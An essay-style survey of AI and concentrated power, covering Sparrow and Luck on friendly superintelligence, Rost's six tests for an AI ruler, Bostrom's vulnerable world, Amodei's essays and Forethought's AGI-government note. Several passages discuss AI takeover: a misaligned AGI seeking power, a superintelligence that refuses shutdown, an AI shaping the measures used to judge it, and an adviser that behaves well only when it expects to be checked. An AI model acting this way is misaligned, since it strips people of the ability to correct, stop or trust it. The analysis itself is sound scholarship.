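*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay has significant flaws and remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The essay's popularity isn't evidence either way, but events have weakened part of its case. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is far harder than passing an exam. The essay's distinction between ability and power has held up better, since mathematicians can use a new proof the day it appears, whereas an army takes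 years to replace its soldiers. It is unclear how long that delay will last and whether institutions will use the time.

The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* takes the opposite view. In its example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the head of the project decides to seize power. The superintelligence could defeat any troops the president sent to the data centres, and the project could ignore any law Congress passed. Democracy would then survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI", whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it first. Even if the project's head were a convinced democrat, his fellow citizens would be in the position of Pettit's slave with a kind master.

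The essay allows two exceptions. A superintelligence might itself protect democracy, though it is unclear whether people would then be free. Alternatively, progress might be slow enough that many people control AI at every stage, and no new model can overpower all the copies of the previous one. The essay considers relying on slow progress extremely risky, since the leading companies are trying to make AI improve itself.

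Several readers disagreed. One thought DARPA would probably hand control to the government, and that officials would step in before the system was ready. He added that Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the atomic bomb, did not take over either. But Oppenheimer had no bombs of his own and could not have run a country with them if he had, which weakens the comparison. Another reader made a better objection, that there was no sign a single superintelligence was likely and that he or she expected many. If three companies reach superintelligence within weeks of one another, the head of the first has to defeat the other two as well as the army to take power.

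The two essays disagree partly about what the word "superintelligence" assumes. Defining it as a system that can defeat any army already assumes that whoever controls it has the power to rule. If it instead means a system that is better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, someone still has to explain how it gets factories, weapons and obedient forces before anyone stops it. O'Sullivan (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about claims that superintelligence is inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that technology leaders promote this idea along with the idea that only they can keep everyone safe, and that people who believe both may give them power they would not otherwise have.

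### What are the odds?

nonplus estimates that there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

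Anyone using the 23% figure has to multiply it by the chance that both assumptions are true. If that chance is 50%, the result is 11.5%. If the true figure under those assumptions were 10% instead of 23%, the same 50% chance would give 5%.

| Chance that both assumptions hold | Chance of this scenario if the estimate is 23% | Chance if the estimate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 2% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 5% |
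| 80% | 18.4% | 8% |

These results do not cover every way a few people might gain control through AI. A dictator might use systems that are not superintelligent or are only partly aligned, and anyone estimating the total risk has to assess those cases separately.

The 23% is also much less precise than it looks. nonplus gives wide ranges and says the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose mistakes, but small changes in the parts can change the result a lot. Suppose a route to power requires four steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The route then has a 24% chance of success. With a 60% chance per step, that falls to 13%, and with 80% it rises to 41%. Few people can tell from intuition whether an unprecedented event has a 60% or an 80% chance.

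Other people's intuitions differ widely. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another forum post, gives more than a 50% chance that the world is heading by default towards stable autocracy. Its author presents a simulation in which the opportunity to prevent this closes around 2027, but expects to be wrong in specific ways and asks readers to challenge the assumptions. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a stable autocracy could be run by many more than 25 people and might not control the whole world's future.

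nonplus's ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages, because it depends less on guesses about superintelligence. Heads of government already command armies and police forces, and can order companies to cooperate. The head of an AI company would have to acquire that kind of power without being stopped by the people who hold it now.

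## Would a friendly superintelligent AI also be a master?

In most of these scenarios, people rule others through AI that obeys them. A superintelligence might instead rule by itself. Many researchers hope to avoid disaster by making such an AI friendly, so that it cares about people's welfare. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even this would be a disaster, because a well-treated pet is still at its owner's mercy.

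### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies the republican theory of freedom to AI. His argument has four premises:

1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice.
3. People could not overthrow it or force it to stop, because it could outwit them.
4. Only its own wishes would then hold it back, however kind those wishes were.

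Sparrow concludes that people living with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree and would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether anyone will build a superintelligence. But if the risk is real, he thinks concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to one.

The first premise is Pettit's, so a defender of negative liberty can reject it. The third is a claim about AI, which Sparrow takes from other writers on superintelligence, who he says treat it as "an article of faith". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. A friendly AI might behave differently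 and let people switch it off. But if it could refuse, people could switch it off only with its permission, like someone who walks through a door that a friendly doorkeeper has left open.

The second premise depends on what the AI controls as well as how clever it is. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, thinks AI would plausibly dominate people in Sparrow's sense if it became capable and numerous enough, ran crucial military and economic systems, and used them to gain wealth and political power. A superintelligence that only answered questions might not meet these conditions, though it could perhaps persuade people to give it more control.

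### Two ways out

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason" in two ways. The powerful must justify their decisions in terms that people accept, and people must be able to stop them if the justification fails. A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service is supposed to do. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for this, but an AI that consults people meets only the first condition, much like the island's five engineers.

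Sparrow also considers an AI that will never want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes ideas about freedom and possibility to their limits, but he still thinks such an AI would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. An AI would preserve their freedom if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to.

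Sparrow has three doubts about building a friendly superintelligent AI. An AI that cannot form certain desires may not be a real agent, or really intelligent. People may not be able to impose such limits on a superintelligence. And if they did, its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from theirs. The third doubt is the most serious, because ideas about human interests change. If people had built such an AI in 1800, it might still be enforcing the views of that time on slavery and women's rights.

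### Should we also want God not to exist?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) explains that if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, nobody needs to work out how likely it is to be friendly. Luck compares this to flying. Most people board planes despite a small risk of crashing, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home without needing to know the odds.

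Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would know the best action and have no irrational impulses to stop it from taking it, so it would also be perfectly good. Yet it could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it. By Sparrow's reasoning, people who want to be free should want God not to exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find this hard to accept.

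Luck looks for a difference between God and a friendly AI that would block the conclusion, and considers four.

| Possible difference | Why Luck thinks it fails |
|---|---|
| God interferes only for good reasons | So might a friendly AI, and people would control neither |
| God might consider people's wishes first | People still couldn't remove God from power |
| God cannot have immoral desires | An AI might have similar limits and still be an agent |
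| People might meet God as equals | God is even further above people than an AI would be |

The third row also weakens Sparrow's doubt that an AI unable to want to harm people could be an agent. Luck points out that you probably can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent, so such an AI might be one too. Sparrow's other two doubts remain, since nobody knows how to build such an AI or how to be sure that its idea of harm is right.

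Having found no relevant difference, Luck questions whether people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which advanced technology has made humanity decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might rival them. If their AI can't act against human interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second outcome is clearly better, although people are less free in it. He concludes that people should want only "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while leaving room for a ruler who would interfere only when that was right.

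Luck compares this with bringing up children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing all of parents' arbitrary power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy, so the aim should be as little domination as possible. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

The story about aliens shows that someone should be able to stop people from committing atrocities, but not that this protector needs unchecked power over everything else. On the neighbouring island, the police can stop a man from poisoning the reservoir, and a court can overrule the police. Luck could reply that all of humanity has gone wrong in his story, so any check that people controlled would fail. That is a good reason for an AI to be able to prevent a massacre against everyone's wishes, but it doesn't justify letting the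 AI decide who gets water in a drought.

Luck and Sparrow are closer than they first appear. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce people's freedom, and says he is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to have such power. Sparrow accepts that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. They disagree mainly about how much freedom is worth giving up, and the republican definition of freedom cannot settle that question.

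### Does it matter that people make and own AI?

Luck's comparison shows that Sparrow's premises apply to more than AI. But AI differs from God in three ways that matter for deciding whether to build it.

Swinburne's God is perfectly good by definition, whereas developers would have to find out whether their AI was good. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats less intelligent beings. An AI that passed would recognise the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid doing so. Passing could be useful evidence of the AI's motives, but it might still have a flaw that nobody noticed. Even if the developers were right to be 95% confident that their AI was good, there would be a one in twenty chance of a bad ruler whom nobody could remove.

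A government or company can also decide not to build a superintelligence, whereas wishing that God did not exist changes nothing. And people do not need an AI guardian the way a baby needs a parent.

Finally, a superintelligence, unlike God, could have an owner. A company that owned one and could change its goals would have, through the AI, the power that Sparrow fears. If the company lost that control, the AI would dominate its owners along with everyone else. People could avoid domination by either the company or the AI only if they controlled the AI together, through institutions that could direct it and shut it down. They can control simpler machines this way, but it is doubtful that they could control a superintelligence.

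### Could machines make people freer?

In 1997, after describing the republic he wanted, Pettit wondered whether human beings were good enough to run it, and wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain it. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit might trust a superintelligence more than Sparrow does, though Luck allows that the remark may be only rhetoric. The remark is about who could live up to a republic's rules and checks, so it gives little support for a ruler who is free of them.

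Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, make a fuller case for machines. Even in a democracy, laws do not apply themselves. A law may let police search anyone they have "reasonable suspicion" about, but the officer on the street has to decide what is reasonable, and courts often defer to that decision. Sparks and Jayaram think this leaves citizens partly at the officer's mercy, even if they can complain afterwards. They argue that automated systems could reduce this kind of domination in three ways:

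- An automated system has no will or intentions, so it cannot be a master.
- It follows its rules without discretion, so people know what to expect.
- It has no moods or pride, so nobody has to flatter it.

Kolodny's theory supports a similar conclusion, because it treats having a superior as the basic complaint. He has written favourably of living under laws inherited from past generations, because the dead are nobody's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram say that automated systems are nobody's social superiors either.

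One objection is that a machine may only carry out the will of its makers. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, general rules fixed in advance are better than an official's case-by-case decisions. But they accept that such rules are not enough. In their example, a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. If citizens have no say over the bank's officials, customers can't challenge the decisions, and the criteria are not ones everyone could accept, the algorithm only carries out the bankers' will. Automation reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept. *Digital Domination*, which is much more critical of algorithms, treats these conditions as compatible with its own argument.

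Sparks and Jayaram would let citizens appeal to a second automated system instead of a human being. This avoids reintroducing human discretion, but the two systems need to be independent. If the same company trained both on the same data, the second might repeat the first one's mistake.

Sparks and Jayaram also feel uneasy about a machine that sends people to prison, even when the sentence is just. They suggest this is because citizens can blame a human judge, who can feel that blame. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes are not allowed to reproach those above them. People can criticise a machine's decision, but there may be nobody to resent, since its designers can say they didn't foresee the case.

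Albania has begun trying something like this. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee public contracts. Rama said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. It quoted the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj as saying that a minister must be accountable to citizens and that no algorithm can be.

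The agency that built Diella then came under investigation for corruption. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In November, Rama nevertheless presented a new centralised system for public contracts that uses Diella, according to Kosova.Today's *Rama luan kartën e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026).

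This shows why Sparks and Jayaram's condition matters, though not that Diella is corrupt. Even a program that can't take a bribe can favour a bidder if a bribed official chooses its rules. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but until it explains how, a company that loses a contract can rely on little more than Rama's word.

Sparks and Jayaram's argument does not extend easily to a superintelligence. They set aside advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will" as a remote possibility, but such an AI could be a master in Pettit's sense. Even today's models have to interpret vague phrases such as "reasonable suspicion", so some discretion has moved from the police officer to the model and the people who trained it.

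### Six tests for an AI ruler

Rost asks whether a superintelligence could have rightful authority, even under favourable conditions. In his example, it has a limited legal mandate, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. It tries to do its job, people have the legal right to override or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. He sets six tests and first applies each to an existing human institution.

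| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | An algorithm used in US criminal sentencing | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
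| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

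Rost calls four of the failures structural, because they would occur however people built the system and would get worse as the gap in ability grew. Two of the four look fixable. The first is that the limits on the AI's mandate would tend to erode, because legislatures would keep giving more work to a system that did it well, and would probably forgive it for exceeding its powers in a crisis. An independent body that ruled on those limits might help. The second is that relying on a single AI would be dangerous if it broke down, but several systems could check one another.

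The other two failures are harder to fix because fixing them requires what Rost calls "cognitive comparability": rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind, so the ruled can follow the rulers' reasons and tell when they are abusing their power. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed this without saying so, because it has always been true. A patient citizen can read even a 200-page judicial opinion, but if a superintelligence's reasons were beyond any human mind, publishing them would not let citizens judge them. Another legal right to object would not help much either if people could not contest its decisions because it was so much more capable.

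He distinguishes this from secrecy. Defendants could not examine the sentencing algorithm because its maker claimed it was a trade secret. That was a serious problem, but a company can publish its method, and people can then understand it.

Losing comparability could also make several safeguards fail at once. When central banks explain themselves badly, legislators can still question them, judge the results and replace their leaders. Suppose three checks each catch 70% of abuses. If they work independently, 2.7% of abuses escape all three. If they all depend on the same overseers' understanding, and succeed or fail together, 30% escape.

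One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler whom nobody can understand was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on the tests, which suggests that they are not biased against experts. This doesn't show that they are the right tests. Someone who cares only about outcomes might accept a ruler whose reasons were a mystery. But that person would still need a way to tell whether the outcomes were good, and Rost points out that a superintelligence might be able to shape the measures people used to judge it.

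A better objection is that a superintelligence's reasoning might be too long for people to follow, but not too strange for them to understand. If it did a thousand years of ordinary human thinking in a day, nobody could read all of it, but a person could understand any single step. Rost accepts that if the obstacle is length rather than strangeness, legitimacy would no longer require new theory. People would then need help checking an enormous number of steps, which other AI systems might provide.

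### Would AI advisers restore the balance?

A weak chess player with a strong program on her phone can spot a grandmaster's blunder that she would never have seen herself. Citizens might similarly use AI advisers to check an AI ruler. This would work best when an adviser pointed to something people could verify. If it told the islanders that the reservoir was two metres lower than the official figure, they could measure it.

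When people can't check the answer, they have to trust the adviser instead of the ruler. They then face Viehoff's problem of identifying the real expert again, because the two machines disagree and the public can't tell which is right. A good record on questions that people can check would be some reason to trust an adviser on the rest, unless the adviser behaved well only when it expected someone to check.

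More advisers would help only if they made different mistakes, which three copies of one model might not. It also matters who supplies them. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* explains that the Albanian government plans to give AI assistants to 83 members of parliament by the end of 2026. The assistants would summarise sessions that members had missed and suggest responses in debates. These services could be useful, but members who relied on them would be taking advice from the government, which it is part of parliament's job to challenge.

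Even excellent advisers would restore only the understanding that Rost thinks people would lose, not the power. The islanders might learn from an adviser exactly how a machine in charge of their water was cheating them, and still be unable to turn it off. Other AI systems might be strong enough to stop it for them. Bales notes that a group of AI systems could set up institutions that limited one another's power over humans. But if people could not control that group either, they would depend on the goodwill of several masters instead of one.

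## Is it ever safer to keep powerful AI in a few hands?

Giving every islander a copy of the plant's manuals would end the five engineers' power. But suppose the manuals also explain how to make a poison that would kill everyone who drank the island's water. If one person in 100,000 would use it, the chance that at least one of the 200,000 islanders would is about 86%. If only the five engineers had the manuals, and they were as likely as anyone else to use the poison, the chance would be about 0.005%. Many people who want to keep the most powerful AI in a few hands fear that, like these manuals, it will give anyone who has it a way to kill a great many people.

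### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where people could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on physics would not have kept the secret for long, and nobody could have collected all the glass. Most people would never have used the discovery, but a few would have destroyed cities out of malice, for ransom or to see what would happen.

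His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless societies leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from carrying out illegal acts, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is now more than a billion people. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks being confident that it is false would be unreasonable.

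Advanced AI could be a black ball, or it could help someone draw one by making a deadly virus easier to design. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warning that across millions of people and a few years, there is "a serious risk of a major attack" that could kill millions.

Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own DNA synthesis machines. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off suspicious customers, whereas the maker of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. This is a good practical reason to restrict a model that could help amateurs cause mass death.

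The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. The lack of a trend is only partly reassuring, because a technology that could destroy civilisation might arrive suddenly. But Hanson is right to ask for evidence, since anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough threat.

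Bostrom's argument also supports mass surveillance, which goes far beyond restricting access to AI. Keeping dangerous knowledge secret is unreliable because other people tend to rediscover it, so if an attack needs only common materials, the only general remedy he finds is to watch everybody. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If it cost $140 per person each year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global income.

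He acknowledges that building such a system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism" even if it were left switched off. It might be possible to design it to operate only if several independent parties agreed. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger.

### Fewer racers and a careful leader

Keeping AI in a few hands might also prevent accidents. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of avoiding a disastrous mistake. The chance that all of them avoid one is 81% with two developers but only 35% with ten. Competition could make mistakes more likely by leaving each developer less time for testing. Bostrom points out that having a careful developer reach a dangerous technology first helps only if careless ones don't soon follow.

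However, nobody outside a sole developer would know enough to spot its mistakes. If this lowered its chance of avoiding disaster to 75%, the world would be safer with two developers that could check each other.

Who leads also matters. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it helps autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny adversaries the hardware. The coalition would gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. If this went well, he thought, it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

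The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls this strategy "fundamentally flawed" and says it is against US security interests. Winning the race helps the democracies only if they can control what they build, and hurrying makes that harder. A government might also use its lead against its own citizens.

Amodei takes up the second problem in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he ranks the groups he worries about. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He would still arm democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits", because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from using its army against its own people. He would rule out using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda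 at home. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei finds it "somewhat awkward" to warn about AI companies while running one. These companies control data centres and frontier models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what it would take to set up an autocracy would be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. But he thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is probably not enough to govern them. He suggests companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without answering to anyone.

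Anthropic benefits if people believe that careful companies in democracies should lead, so that part of his case deserves close examination. His warning about companies is more credible because it goes against his interest. But promises do little to constrain a company that can withdraw them, just as laws do little to constrain a dictator who can repeal them.

### An "AGI dictatorship"

The founders of OpenAI argued about a similar danger in 2017, while discussing how to turn the nonprofit into a company that could raise billions of dollars. One of them, Elon Musk, wanted to be chief executive and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, and that he would then be satisfied with about a quarter of the influence.

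Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed their objections on September 20, and OpenAI (2024) later published the email. They wrote that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had told them that he didn't want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, so they thought it unwise to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

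Musk had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They questioned Sam Altman's motives too, asking how AGI connected to his political goals, and admitted that the prospect of making money had led them to neglect control. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying.

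OpenAI published these emails during a lawsuit with Musk, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad. They don't show that he would have abused his power. But much as republican theorists object even to a kind master, Sutskever and Brockman objected to what the structure would let Musk do, whether or not he would do it.

The founders' later history also shows why it is hard to avoid both a monopoly and a race. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left the next month and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. A new competitor makes one person less likely to control AGI, but it also gives other developers another reason to hurry.

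### Obedient AI and dangerous operators

Safety researchers often hope to prevent an AI takeover by making AI do what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this could increase the danger of people misusing AI. An AGI with goals that nobody intended might seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Alignment would remove that motive, but it would also let malicious or reckless operators carry out plans that an unreliable AI would have spoiled.

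Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AI would try to take over, because more specialised methods might serve its goals better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a capable enough AI could use those methods and also seek power, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in other ways. They claim only that the danger is credible, not that it has been established.

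For the second danger, they draw on the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that people with a near-monopoly of aligned AGI might have far more power than any existing technology provides, and that someone would almost certainly misuse it in time. He suggested that liberal democracies should instead develop AGI over generations, so that it would exist alongside people without being the tool of particular operators. This might prevent a human dictatorship, but if the AI didn't have to obey anyone, people would face Sparrow's problem of a master they could not overrule.

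Suppose an AGI that disobeys its operators has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows what happens if researchers raise the chance that it obeys from 50% to 90%.

| Chance that operators of an obedient AI cause a catastrophe | Total risk if it has a 50% chance of obeying | Total risk if it has a 90% chance of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% |

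Better alignment halves the risk in the first row, changes nothing in the second and increases the risk in the third. In this example, better alignment helps only if the operators are less dangerous than a disobedient AI. Someone who shares Herd's optimism about secure rulers will expect the first row to apply. The table counts all catastrophes as equally bad, so people who would rather live under a dictator than risk extinction should give more weight to whichever danger is more likely to kill everyone.

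Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that researchers could in principle avoid the trade-off. For example, an AI that refused to help anyone, including its developers, overthrow a government would be less useful to plotters. But they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, so they consider good governance essential. Giving more people access would not solve the problem by itself. If many people each had an obedient AGI, any of them could try to use it to subjugate the rest.

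### No monopoly on intelligence

In *All Watched Over*, Barak rejects the idea that safety requires putting a government, a safety-conscious company or an aligned AI in charge. He writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including AI itself. He is responding partly to a passage in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about a future economy in which AI systems give people resources for doing what the systems think makes sense to reward. Barak compares this to a parent rewarding children, and thinks it is close to a benevolent dictatorship. Amodei mentioned it as one of several possibilities, and said they all had "tons of possible problems".

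Barak also warns that people have long cited threats, including real ones, to justify taking away others' freedoms. Soviet spies were operating in the United States during Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign of the 1950s, and the NSA faced real terrorists when it carried out the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden later revealed. In both cases, Barak says, people realised in hindsight that the loss of freedom had not been worth it.

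These cases are good reasons to distrust officials who say that an emergency requires more power. They don't refute Bostrom's argument, because neither the spies nor the terrorists could have killed a billion people. Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts some safeguards. He wants evidence about how serious the risks are and how well the safeguards work, and he thinks that pursuing perfect safety would fail and deprive people of their liberty.

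But avoiding a monopoly may not be enough to keep people free. Amodei points out that several powers could each have advanced AI, be unable to defeat one another, and still repress their own populations, as the superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Similarly, if the island had three water plants but each household could get water from only one of them, whoever ran that plant would still have power over the household.

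Spreading power as widely as possible doesn't guarantee freedom either. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of two opposite failures. One is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AGI to watch and control everyone. The other is an "absent Leviathan", a state that can't govern because private groups with AGI have become too strong. The terms come from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where neither the state nor society overpowers the other.

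If every islander had the poison recipe, a gang could threaten to use it unless everyone else obeyed. The islanders would then be free of the engineers but subject to the gang. A state strong enough to stop the gang could protect their freedom, provided they could also control the state. Bullock and colleagues therefore recommend strengthening both the state and its citizens, with human oversight of automated agencies, technology that protects privacy, and new ways for people to take part in government. The corridor is a helpful picture, but it doesn't show how close a particular country is to either edge.

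### Could emergency rule be temporary?

Even people who fear concentrated power might accept it for a short time in an emergency. In the Roman Republic, for example, a consul could appoint a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, to carry out a particular task such as fighting a war. The dictator had to step down when the task was finished, and after six months at most. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an invading army and resigned on the sixteenth day. The story may be partly legend, but dozens of dictators did give up the office.

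Rome's six-month limit on dictators worked while the army would obey the dictator's successor. It did little to restrain generals once their soldiers were loyal to them, expected them to provide land, and would fight for them against the state. Sulla captured Rome with his army and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit. He later resigned, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

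| Roman limit | Difficulty in applying it to AI |
|---|---|
| Other people appoint the dictator | The leaders of a company may gain power just by building the best AI |
| He has a particular task | "Keeping AI safe" has no obvious end, and the same AI can do many other tasks |
| He serves for at most six months | The holder may be much more powerful by the end, and nobody else may be able to take over |

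A legislature could preserve the first limit by appointing the head of a public AI project. The second limit would work best for a narrow task. For example, a company might withhold a model that is good at finding software flaws until other companies have had six months to fix them. The second limit would be harder to apply if people discovered how to make a pandemic virus. A war eventually ends, but they might never be able to say that the danger from the virus was over.

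The time limit is the hardest to preserve. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month term would bring five years of ordinary progress, and the holder could become far stronger than everyone else in that time, which a Roman dictator did not. A deadline would be enforceable only if other people already controlled something the holder needed, such as the data centres, and would refuse to let him use it after his term expired.

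### Should a government or a company lead?

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Its recommendations are tentative and apply only to that scenario.

The note favours a government project over a private one because corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested at doing so. A company's AGI would probably be aligned either to its chief executive, which would make dictatorship likely, or to a governance system that the chief executive might outwit or ignore. Even if the system worked, the company's largest shareholders would have power over everyone else. Democratic governments have more legitimacy, and the note predicts that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, perhaps in haste.

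But the note also says that a private company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's government has much more force and can step in. If the government takes over the project, it removes this outside check. Courts and a legislature may limit the president who then controls the AI, but nonplus estimates that most of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from routes that involve a head of government. Moving AI from a company to a government therefore gives control to someone who is usually more accountable but would be harder to stop.

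Forethought proposes involving several governments, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The note recommends a coalition of democracies rather than all countries, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to the whole world. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain control by rapidly creating millions of digital citizens. The coalition would offer other countries major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, so that they would be less likely to steal the AI or attack the project.

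These countries would still have no vote, which was Richard Price's complaint about British rule of the American colonies. The note suggests an interim arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, like the one that first governed Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. But unlike Intelsat, a coalition with a superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone who wanted better terms, so outsiders would be relying on its goodwill unless they still had some bargaining power.

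### When each side is right

Keeping a particular AI capability in a few hands can be safer if the capability would let a small group kill very large numbers of people and defences could not stop them in time. The restriction also has to work. If others will have the same capability in six months, withholding it can give people time to prepare, but that doesn't justify permanent control. The holders must also be less dangerous than the people they exclude, which is hard to be sure of if nobody can inspect or remove them.

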